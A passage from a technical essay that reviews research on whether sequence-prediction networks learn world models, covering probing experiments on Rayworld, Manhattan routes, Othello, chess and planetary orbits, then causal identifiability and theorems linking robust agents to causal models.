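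Brodjian and colleagues built a test closer to measurement. In "Rayworld", two discs move at constant speed across a flat area, and an observer looks in from one side along 128 rays. Each frame is a row of 128 pixels showing the brightness of the nearest disc on each ray. The distance to a disc never appears directly, so a predictor has to infer it from how many rays the disc covers and which disc blocks the other.

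The networks predicted the next frame almost as well as the best possible predictor. A linear probe recovered the positions and velocities with an R² of 0.872, compared with 0.305 from the raw frames, which would count as a world model by the standards of many probing papers. But a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.945 even on an untrained network, so much of the information was easy to extract without training the network.

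Brodjian and colleagues learned more by editing the activations. When they changed them until the linear probe reported a disc's new position exactly, the predicted frame hardly changed, and the edit score was −0.10. The score rose to +0.59 when they trained a separate function to produce a full set of activations from the desired positions. After examining the layers, they suggest that the network shifts the recent rows of pixels and gradually refines them into the next row, without ever forming a map of the discs. The separate function seems to succeed by writing in a rough version of that row. If they are right, the network is much closer to a model of the data than Othello-GPT is, even though its predictions are nearly perfect.

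This supports the cautious sceptic's reluctance to generalise from games, but the difference seems to depend partly on what the records require of the network. Brodjian and colleagues retrained a version with eight rays on frames from changing viewpoints. The network had to settle its internal state before it received the next viewpoint, so a state that was good for only one view was no longer enough. The score for edits along the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55. The improvement was smaller with 128 rays, and it disappeared when the network could look back at all the earlier frames after learning the viewpoint.

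## Does accurate prediction recover the mechanism? Street maps and orbits

The Rayworld networks predicted almost perfectly, apparently without a map of the discs. In two papers, Keyon Vafa of Harvard and his colleagues study this gap between predicting well and recovering the mechanism on a larger scale, using directions through Manhattan and the orbits of planets.

### Directions through Manhattan

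In the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues described Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, each with a compass direction. They took real pickup and drop-off points from taxi records but generated the routes themselves. They made one collection of shortest routes, one of shortest routes after randomly changing street lengths to imitate traffic, and one of random walks. Each entry listed an origin, a destination and the directions between them. The researchers trained a transformer on each collection to predict the next direction.

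Given a new origin and destination, the networks produced a valid route at least 96 percent of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97 percent of the time. The next turn they predicted as most probable was almost always legal.

Vafa and colleagues then applied two stricter tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The state of a journey is the current intersection and the destination. The compression test checks whether a network treats two routes to the same state alike. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The network accepted a continuation if it gave every turn a probability above 1 percent. If it rejected even one, the pair of routes counted as a failure.

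The distinction test takes pairs of different states and looks for continuations that are legal from only one of them. On the walker's line, for example, LL is legal from position 3 but not from position 2. Recall is the share of such continuations that the network also accepts only from the correct state. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that agree with the street map.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe for the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
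|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect model of shortest routes would give zero probability to any legal turn that led the long way round, so it would miss most of the continuations that the street map allows. The low recall in the first two rows is therefore not clear evidence that the networks learned their data badly. The random walks are a fairer test because they include every kind of legal turn. The network trained on them told different states apart almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to treat identical states alike. When the researchers looked only one turn ahead, it passed every time.

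The researchers also wrote a program that drew the map implied by 6,400 of a network's routes. The program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when the network made a turn that did not exist. The resulting maps contained streets that pointed the wrong way for their labels and flyovers across other streets. To test whether random errors could explain this, the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, and the program drew a map much closer to Manhattan. The drawings assume that some fixed map lies behind the routes. It may be more accurate to say that the network's errors fit no possible map than that the network had stored a strange one.

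The researchers found a practical weakness by testing detours. While a network was giving directions, they sometimes replaced its turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. They did the same with moves by the two original Othello-GPT networks. The table gives the share of routes or games that remained valid.

| Training data | No detours | 1 percent of moves | 10 percent | 50 percent |
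|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes, with altered lengths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Championship Othello | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random Othello | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A shortest route never contains a wrong turn, so the first network had no examples of what to do after one. The sceptics' point about contexts with zero weight in training applies here, and the effect was large. Training on more varied routes removed most of the problem, even though the network was still not given a map. On the compression test, the Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00.

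The paper also tested language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was only 0.21, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of clues and rejected it after another set that left the same seatings possible.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, object that the compression and distinction scores depend on an ad hoc probability threshold. To avoid it, they played chess against 24 transformers and watched for illegal replies. Their strongest opponent always chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 networks was reliable, and this opponent forced an illegal move in at least 97 percent of games against those trained on random games.

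Balogh and Jelasity's results also suggest that random data are not always better for learning rules. Against an opponent that moved at random, a network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67 percent of games. One trained on 8 million games played by chess engines did so in 15 percent, and one trained on 16 million human games in 11 percent. They also found that the board position they decoded with probes had little causal connection with most networks' predictions. However, they probed only the last layer, so a representation of the board in an earlier layer could still have affected the predictions.

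### Testing how a network learns something new

A network could do badly on these tests and still have learned something useful for other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore examined how networks adapt to new tasks. (A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to many uses.) The way a network generalizes from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. If it has learned that sequences of moves lead to positions on a line, it should tend to give the same answer for all sequences that end at the same position.

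The inductive bias probe tests this. For the line, the researchers gave each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1. They took 100 sequences labelled according to their final positions, trained the network a little further on them (which is called fine-tuning), and recorded its answers for other sequences. They did this with 100 such sets of labelled examples. Two scores describe the result:

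respecting states = P(same answer | same state)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

The researchers rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that answered 0 to everything would score perfectly on respecting states without distinguishing any of them.

They tested five kinds of network, each already trained to predict moves. The networks' top prediction was always a legal move on the line and was legal more than 99 percent of the time in Othello.

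| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The transformer did worst on the line. The other four designs carry a running summary from one token to the next, which suits a task where the position changes by one step at a time. Scores were high for lines with two or three positions and fell as the lines got longer. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* likewise reports that the systems modelled the simplest cases realistically, but that this ability faded quickly as the cases became more complex.

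The Othello scores are harder to interpret. An untrained transformer scored 0.708 for respecting states and 0.843 for distinguishing them, so learning to predict moves left the first score almost unchanged and lowered the second. Yet the same training helped when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to report which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer was 95.6 percent accurate with the earlier training and 75.4 percent accurate without it. It had evidently learned something useful about the board that the two scores did not measure.

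The paper claims that networks with better scores also do better on such tasks. It supports this with correlations between accuracy on three tasks and a ratio of the two scores, in which a higher ratio is better. It reports the correlations as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without their signs. Recalculating them from the paper's tables, using all ten trained and untrained networks, gives almost exactly the same sizes but with a minus sign, which means that networks with better ratios did worse. One untrained network with an extreme ratio exaggerates the effect, but the correlations remain negative without it. These figures are therefore not evidence that a good score on the probe predicts success on new tasks.

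### Boards with the same legal moves

Another part of the analysis is more convincing. Vafa and colleagues suspected that networks trained to predict moves tend to group states by their legal next moves. On the line, this would group positions 2, 3 and 4 together. In Othello, it would group together any boards with the same legal moves.

To test the idea, they split the score for distinguishing states into two parts. The transformer scored 0.458 on pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different legal moves. All five networks scored higher on the second kind of pair, both in Othello and on the line. They also fine-tuned a network to produce the whole board. Even when it got some squares wrong, its board often had the same legal moves as the real one.

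This finding is compatible with the earlier evidence from Othello-GPT, whose activations distinguished boards even when the next moves were the same. A network can have the complete board in its activations and still give similar answers for two boards when it has only 100 labelled examples to learn from. Training on the next move seems to make some differences between boards much more prominent than others, without removing the rest.

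### Orbits without Newton's law

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper repeats a famous step in the history of physics. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, with the Sun at one focus, and could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of force that also applies to many other things:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits would also have something like Newton's law.

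They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and recorded the positions of the planets and their star either weekly or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, treated each bin as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stayed where it was.

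Vafa and colleagues then ran the inductive bias probe, using labels that were linear functions of the true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They gave the same task to an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as input. The transformer generalized from the examples very differently from the oracle. It often gave similar answers for orbits in different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

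Next they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet of our solar system, supplying the correct force at 1 percent of the recorded points. Its predictions were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force across thousands of simulated systems, and summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials.

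It never found Newton's law in the transformer's predictions, though it found it every time in the oracle's. In five samples of the transformer's predictions, it found five different formulas, including

force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and force ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)).

Three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They are probably reading too much into the formulas. The same fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and only the selection of 1,000 points changed. The search has to return a formula even when the numbers follow no simple rule, and it will then tend to return a different one each time. One of the two masses, the planet's, is at most a thousandth of the Sun's, so in the simulation's units one of the two formulas above is practically a constant. The results support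 the simpler conclusion that the predictions did not follow Newton's law.

### Do the recorded positions determine the force?

Before blaming the network, we should check whether its training data contained enough information to calculate the force. A planet's acceleration towards its star is

acceleration = G × mass of the star / r²,

and the force on it is its own mass times this acceleration. The planet's mass does not appear in the formula for its motion, for the same reason that a heavier weight does not change the rate of a pendulum. Planets in the simulation ranged from a ten-millionth to a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Two planets at the ends of this range could leave practically the same record while the force on one was 10,000 times the force on the other.

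The orbital period depends on the sum of the two masses, but even the heaviest planet in the simulation changes the period by no more than 0.1 percent, and the period does not show how the sum divides between planet and star. A planet also pulls its star slightly back and forth. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.005 of the distance between the Earth and the Sun, roughly a third of the width of one bin. A heavy planet far from a light star could move the star by several bins, but only if the simulation allowed the star to move. Vafa and colleagues describe the Sun's movements as negligible and place it at the origin in an example they print.

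So the main training data contained almost no information about a planet's mass, and no network could have learned from these data alone how strong the force would be in a new system. The oracle could work this out because the researchers gave it the masses. To that extent the comparison is unfair, and the sceptics' premise that different processes can produce the same records explains part of the failure.

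It does not explain all of it, because several of the tests did not require the planet's mass. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1. The masses then cancel, leaving

scaled force = (closest distance / current distance)².

A planet at twice its closest distance has a scaled force of one quarter, whatever its mass. The network got this value wrong even though the planet's positions determine it.

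In the test on simulated systems, the fine-tuning data included the correct force at two points on every test orbit. The masses stay the same along an orbit, so force × r² is constant and can be calculated from one labelled point. In a smaller experiment in the paper, the researchers gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and a few "outcomes", without telling them that these were forces. In one example, r² is 728.3 and the outcome is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at the point (−26.06, −7.01), so the constant is 0.02118. At a much later point, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is 656.5, so the force must be 0.02118 / 656.5, or 3.23 × 10⁻⁵. The language models didn't need to know the masses either, but their answers were mostly poor. The transformer's task was harder, since it had to learn the constant for each orbit during fine-tuning instead of working it out from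 a prompt.

The best check is a control experiment in the paper's appendix. Vafa and colleagues trained another transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies with similar masses, with positions measured from their common centre of mass. The heavier body stays closer to the centre, so the ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of the masses. If we measure masses in Suns, distances in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun, and time in years, the total follows from Kepler's third law:

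m₁ + m₂ = (average separation)³ / (period)².

Records of these systems that are long and precise enough therefore determine both masses. Yet the results were almost the same as before, and symbolic regression gave force ∝ m₁ / e^r. Some records would have been less informative than others, because a weekly record of two light bodies on a wide orbit covers only a small part of one revolution. Even so, this control makes it hard to attribute the whole failure to missing information about mass.

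### Can fine-tuning destroy what it is meant to measure?

Another objection is that the test may alter the representations it is meant to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and examined the network's activations during fine-tuning. In the deeper layers, they came to look nothing like the original ones. The network had reduced its error by discarding quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance from the star, and relying on constants such as mass. The paper calls this a destructive intervention. If it is right, the network may have represented speed and distance well before fine-tuning.

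The objection weakens the claim that the original network lacked these quantities, but it does less to show that the network is a useful source of physical understanding. Fine-tuning is a common way to adapt a foundation model to a new task, and a representation that disappears when somebody tries to use it for physics has limited value. The inductive bias probe therefore seems to measure how a network adapts under a particular training procedure. The Othello scores also depended on the number of labelled examples. With 10 examples, the transformer scored 0.862 for respecting states and 0.363 for distinguishing them, while with 500 it scored 0.578 and 0.853.

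### Ellipses and forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design, starting with the bins. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers that starts out random, so the lists for neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for distant bins. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

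Liu and colleagues examined the trained network from the 2025 paper and found that a linear probe could recover a bin's true coordinate from these lists with an R² of about 0.86. The resulting map had the right overall arrangement, but a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. In smaller experiments on simple waves, the error in such maps grew with the number of bins and shrank with the amount of data. By their formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

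Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker", because a network needs distances to calculate forces. That may be too strong, since the probe examined only the representations of the input tokens, and the network's very accurate predictions suggest that later layers represented the planets' positions more accurately. They acknowledge that the map could exist in a nonlinear form. But a poor linear map might help explain why the network did so badly with labels that were linear functions of position and velocity.

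They instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When a network predicts many steps ahead, it takes its own slightly wrong predictions as input, and without bins to round them off, the errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect records. With a moderate amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

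The network still did not clearly represent forces. With a window of 100 earlier positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9. They recovered the ellipse's long and short axes, and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the sun, much more accurately, with an R² of about 0.998. The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the whole record and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

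When Liu and colleagues shortened the window to two positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. At intermediate lengths, the network became steadily more Keplerian and less Newtonian as the window grew. They take this as evidence that window length determines which kind of world model a transformer learns.

There is a simple reason why two positions should favour the force. For a short time step,

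next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

The spring's acceleration was −4 times its position and the time step was 0.1 seconds, so the formula gives 1.96 × current − previous, almost the same as the earlier rule. A network that receives only two positions has to calculate something close to the acceleration, because that is the only other quantity the formula needs. But the same formula makes the probe's success less impressive, because anyone who has the two positions and the network's prediction can rearrange it to get the approximate acceleration. The force is therefore close to being a simple function of the input and output, and by Li and colleagues' standard it would be only weakly emergent. Liu and colleagues also did not edit the activations to check that the network used the force.

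The forces in this experiment are also simpler than those in the 2025 paper. Every simulated star had the same mass, and the planet's mass did not enter the equation, so "force" here means acceleration, which depends only on the planet's position. This avoids the problem of the missing masses, but it left the network with no examples from which to learn the effect of a heavier star. The network might predict where a planet would go after a push, if the new orbit resembled those in its training data. It could not predict what would happen if the Sun were five percent heavier, which is the test that distinguishes a simulator from an orrery.

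### Would this count as discovery?

Sceptics can reasonably cite the orbit experiments against the claim that excellent prediction proves a network has found the mechanism. A network that predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999 still predicted force very poorly, and the ellipse-fitting network predicted well without clearly representing force. Their opponents can reply that the outcome changed with the form of the input and the length of the window, even though every network learned only from recorded positions. The 2025 failure therefore does not prove a general limit on learning from records.

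It is harder to say who should get the credit for the improvement. Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs only the current position and the previous one. They argue that the assumption is still very general, since it is only that the future depends on the recent past and includes nothing about gravity, masses or inverse squares. Many earlier systems had much more physics built in. Pablo Lemos and others recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data in a 2023 study that Vafa and colleagues cite, but their network was designed to obey Newton's laws of motion.

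Scientists also rely on general assumptions, so using one does not disqualify the result. But it is unclear how anyone would have known to choose this one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, longer windows gave more accurate predictions, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. If a researcher who had never heard of Newton had tried several lengths and kept the best predictor, they would have chosen Kepler's ellipses. They also would not have thought to probe for force, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes require someone to know in advance what to look for.

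The result would be closer to a discovery if a criterion chosen without reference to Newton had selected the short window. One candidate is accuracy on systems unlike those in the training data. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would do better on such systems, but they did not test this. Newton's law had to fit the Moon, the tides and falling objects as well as planetary orbits, and Kepler's ellipses do not predict how a stone falls from a tower.

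## Can recorded data fix their causes, and what do interventions add?

The orbit networks learned from records of planets that nobody had disturbed. A smaller example shows what such records cannot determine. A sealed box has two lights, X and Y, and once a second we log whether each is on (1) or off (0). Each light is on half the time, and the two agree in 90 percent of the entries.

One box that would behave like this tosses a coin every second to set X. Y then copies X 90 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. In another box, the coin sets Y, and X copies Y 90 percent of the time. In a third, the coin sets a hidden switch, which X copies every time and Y copies 90 percent of the time. All three boxes produce the same log, with both lights on in 45 percent of the entries, both off in 45 percent, and each of the two mixed combinations in 5 percent.

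Now somebody connects a battery to one of the lights and forces it on.

| What happens in the box | Y is on when X happens to be on | Y is on when somebody forces X on | X is on when somebody forces Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden switch causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A network trained on the log could learn the first column of numbers perfectly, but a longer log or a larger network would not help it choose a row. As with the spring and the pendulum, a preference for simple rules would not help either, because the first two boxes are mirror images of each other.

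### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about such systems into three levels. Seeing covers what we can infer about one variable from observing another, such as the probability that Y is on given that X is on. Doing covers the effects of interventions, such as the probability that Y is on after somebody forces X to be on. Pearl writes this as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), to distinguish it from P(Y = 1 | X = 1). Imagining covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

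Recorded data and interventions can give very different answers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an invented hospital and a disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who does. Doctors prescribe it mainly for high blood pressure, which in this population only resistant patients have.

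| Question | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: what share of these patients survived? | 74 percent | 32 percent |
| Doing: what share would survive if this applied to everyone? | 25 percent | 40 percent |

A network trained to predict survival from these records would correctly associate the drug with survival. If an official decided to treat everybody because of that association, survival would fall from 44 percent, the overall rate under the doctors' prescribing, to 25 percent. At the level of imagining, only about 2 percent of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. The doctors were therefore choosing their patients well, although neither row of the table shows this.

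Even experiments leave open some questions about individual cases. Suppose we have forced both lights on and off many times and established that X causes Y. The mechanism could be the original one, in which Y copies X 90 percent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. It could also be one in which Y copies X 80 percent of the time, is stuck on 10 percent of the time and is stuck off the other 10 percent. Under either mechanism, Y is on with probability 0.9 when we force X on and 0.1 when we force X off.

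The two mechanisms also differ in what would have happened to Y if X had been off during a second when both lights were in fact on. With the original mechanism, Y would certainly have been off, because it must have been copying X. With the other, there is a probability of 0.1/0.9, or one in nine, that Y was stuck on and would have stayed on. We cannot test this, because we would have to run the same second again with X off.

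Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such gaps are normal. Under their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which applies to any finite set of variables whose causal relations contain no loops, complete information at one level is almost never enough to answer every question at a higher one. "Almost never" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing, because for every system there is another with the same records and a different response to some intervention. Exceptions do occur between doing and imagining, for example when Y always copies X exactly.

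Ibeling and Icard (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, using a different mathematical notion of a negligible set. This suggests that the result does not depend on one particular way of measuring "almost".

These results strengthen the sceptics' premise that different processes can produce the same records. But they don't rule out causal inference in general, and Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly warn against reading their theorem that way. Much of their field is about which assumptions make particular inferences possible.

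The theorem also classifies data by how they were produced, regardless of whether the learner took part. A log that recorded when somebody had forced a light on would count as data about doing, even for a network that never acted on the box itself.

### When the causes are not in the records

The log at least lists the two lights by name. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, point out that many datasets contain only indirect measurements of the things that matter, such as pixels, sound frequencies or the letters of a text. A learner then has to work out both what the hidden causes are and how they affect each other, a problem called causal representation learning.

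A hidden cause is identifiable if the data fix it, meaning that no other process of the kind considered would have produced the same distribution of data. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that hidden causes are generally not identifiable, even if we know they are independent of each other, when any function at all could have produced the data from them. For example, suppose we convert each person's height into a percentile, and their weight into a percentile among people of the same height. The two percentiles are independent, and together they determine the original height and weight, so they qualify as independent hidden causes of the data. If we had started with weight instead, we would have got a different pair that qualifies equally well.

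Francesco Locatello and colleagues developed a related argument for neural networks in 2019, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, apply it to text. Suppose two hidden numbers lie behind a document, c for its tone and z for its topic. They are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new numbers,

a = (c + z)/√2 and b = (c − z)/√2.

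These also have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent because they are jointly normal with zero covariance. Since c = (a + b)/√2 and z = (a − b)/√2, any program that generates documents from c and z can be rewritten to generate exactly the same documents from a and b. No training objective that depends only on the documents can therefore favour one pair over the other.

*The Proxy Presumption* goes too far in concluding that tone and topic are inextricably mixed. The argument shows that the data do not single out c, but a network's inductive bias might still lead it to c. And if the network represented a and b instead, a linear probe could recover the tone by adding them and dividing by √2. Nothing in the network would mark this combination as special. The researcher would have supplied that information by training the probe on documents labelled by tone.

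### What makes hidden causes identifiable

One remedy is to restrict the functions that could have produced the data. a and b are independent only because c and z are normally distributed. If c and z were spread evenly between −1 and 1, a could reach its largest value only when both were 1, and b would then be 0. So a and b would not be independent, and a learner who knew that the original causes were independent and that the mixing was linear could reject a and b as the causes.

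Similar restrictions can reveal the direction of causation, as Patrik Hoyer and others showed in 2008. Let X be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let Y be X² plus or minus 0.1, decided by a coin toss. If X causes Y, the noise does not depend on X. In the other direction, a Y near 0 means that X is 0, while a Y near 4 means that X is either −2 or 2, so X cannot be a function of Y plus independent noise. If we assume that effects have this form, we can infer from the records that X is the cause. That assumption has to come from outside the records, and it would not help with the two lights, whose log is symmetrical.

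Data from several environments can sometimes show which variable is the cause when data from one environment cannot. Suppose a second box has the same design but a biased coin, so that X is on 80 percent of the time. If X causes Y, Y is still on in 90 percent of the seconds when X is on, but X is on in 97 percent of the seconds when Y is on, up from 90. If Y causes X, the second figure stays at 90 percent and the first rises to 98. Provided that only the coin has changed, the figure that stays the same is the one that gives how often the effect is on when the cause is on. Jiang and Aragam cite work by Perry and others (2022) that turns this idea into a method, which looks for the causal graph that requires the fewest mechanisms to have changed between environments. The second box would still not rule out the hidden switch, because X copies the switch exactly and the figures would be the same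 as if X caused Y.

The order of events is another clue, because an effect cannot precede its cause. If Y changes a second after X, the change in Y did not cause the change in X. But a hidden switch could change X first and Y a second later, just as a barometer falls before a storm without causing it. Takens's theorem shows that a sequence of readings can also reveal a system's hidden state, but this doesn't show how the system would respond if somebody intervened.

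Interventions are the most direct remedy, and they help much more when we know what was changed. Suppose someone sometimes sets one of our lights by tossing a separate coin, and during those stretches the lights agree only half the time. If we know that there is no hidden switch and that X was the light being set, we can conclude that Y normally causes X. If we don't know which light was set, either direction is still possible. Jiang and Aragam use an almost identical example. They also cite a result by Eberhardt and others (2006) that when there are more than two variables and all of them are visible, one known intervention on each variable except one is enough to find the causal graph, and in the worst case fewer are not enough.

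Jiang and Aragam's own theorem covers a harder case, in which the causes are hidden and nobody knows which of them each intervention changed. They prove that the graph is still identifiable, apart from the direction of certain links. The proof does not assume that effects are linear or that the number of hidden causes is known. It does require one intervention for every hidden cause, and each cause must leave a detectable trace in the measurements. When they dropped any one of their main assumptions, they could construct two different graphs that fitted all the data. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and it recovers which hidden causes affect which, but not their values.

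### Learned representations as measurements

Researchers need to know whether a particular trained network has found the right hidden causes. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats each learned representation as a measuring instrument. A representation "exclusively measures" a hidden cause if it depends on that cause alone, just as a good thermometer responds only to temperature.

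A high probe score cannot establish this when the hidden causes affect each other. Suppose one cause, Z₁, influences another through the equation

Z₂ = Z₁ + noise,

and the noise has a third of the variance of Z₁. A representation that contains Z₁ and nothing else will still predict Z₂ with an R² of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. Someone who looked only at the probe's score might conclude that the network had represented Z₂ as well.

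Yao and colleagues propose testing whether each representation is still related to each hidden cause once all the other causes are known. In the example, the representation and Z₂ are unrelated once Z₁ is known, so the test would find no separate measurement of Z₂. Their score, T-MEX, counts the places where the resulting pattern differs from the one the researchers expected, so a perfect match scores 0.

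They tried it on simulated data with three hidden causes, to estimate how strongly one visible variable affected another. Z₁ influenced both visible variables, so the estimate had to account for it.

| Network | T-MEX (lower is better) | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Insufficiently trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fully trained, then deliberately mixed with Z₂ and Z₃ | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

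The mixed representation in the last row had an R² of 0.94 for the cause it was supposed to measure, high enough to pass many probing tests. But it failed the new test, and the error in the estimated effect followed the T-MEX score much more closely than it followed R².

The paper's second experiment used videos of groups of three ants. Biologists had given a treatment to randomly chosen groups to see whether it changed how much the ants groomed each other. Yao and colleagues compared 2,400 networks for recognising grooming. Among those that were more than 80 percent accurate, networks with a T-MEX of 0 gave, on average, less biased estimates of the treatment's effect than those with a T-MEX of 1. A network can recognise grooming accurately and still make errors that depend on the treatment, which distorts the comparison between groups.

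This test is stricter than an ordinary probe, but it relies more on the researcher. It requires examples in which the true values of the causes are known, so it cannot reveal a cause that nobody has thought of. It also does not show which causes affect which others. Yao and colleagues' criterion for the truth of the assumed causal model is agreement with randomised studies, which use interventions.

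### Does a capable agent need a model of the causes?

The results so far concern what a learner can find out. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) instead asked what an agent must have learned if it already copes well with interventions.

The lights show how their argument works. An agent has to guess whether Y is on without seeing either light. A referee forces X on with probability p, which the agent knows, and otherwise forces X off. If X causes Y, the probability that Y is on is 0.9 × p, so the best guess changes from "off" to "on" when p passes 0.56. If X does not cause Y, the probability is 0.5 × p, which is never more than one half, so "off" is always at least as good a guess as "on". We can therefore work out the effect of X on Y from a perfect agent's guesses alone, by varying p and noting where the guess changes.

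Richens and Everitt prove a far more general version. Their agent makes one decision in an environment with any finite number of variables, some of which it may not observe. It knows which intervention occurred. Interventions can set a variable to a value, shift it or reverse it, alone or in random mixtures like the referee's. The agent's decision must not affect its reward by changing the environment, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. For almost all such tasks, the best decisions under all these interventions determine the complete causal graph, with its probabilities, for every variable that affects the reward. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with the causal model can work out the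 best decisions.

The main objection to the theorem is that it assumes an agent that does well after any intervention on any relevant variable, and no one has shown that a real system does. Richens and Everitt acknowledge this, and expect that an agent that copes with fewer interventions would have learned part of the causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the reward through the environment, which allows diagnosing a patient but not treating one. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove this condition, and Kori and Russo cite a follow-up whose title claims the result "even under mediation", meaning when actions do affect the reward this way.

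Another objection, which is partly fair, is that the theorem assumes its conclusion, because an agent that responds correctly to every intervention must in some sense know what interventions do. But the agent only ever reports a single decision, and it is not obvious that such decisions would reveal how hidden variables affect each other. A more serious limitation is that the theorem shows only that somebody could calculate the causal model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not store the model in any usable form, and could instead look up each correct decision in an enormous table.

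Both sides of the dispute can use this result. It supports the view that sufficiently robust behaviour requires a model of the causes. But as Richens and Everitt point out, it also means that no training method can produce an agent that robust if the training data do not identify the causal model. A network trained only on our log could not reliably guess correctly in the referee's game, however accurately it predicted the log.

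### Agents that can reach many goals

A second theorem varies the agent's goal instead of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that observes the full state of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. A goal can have up to n steps in sequence and can include alternatives. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

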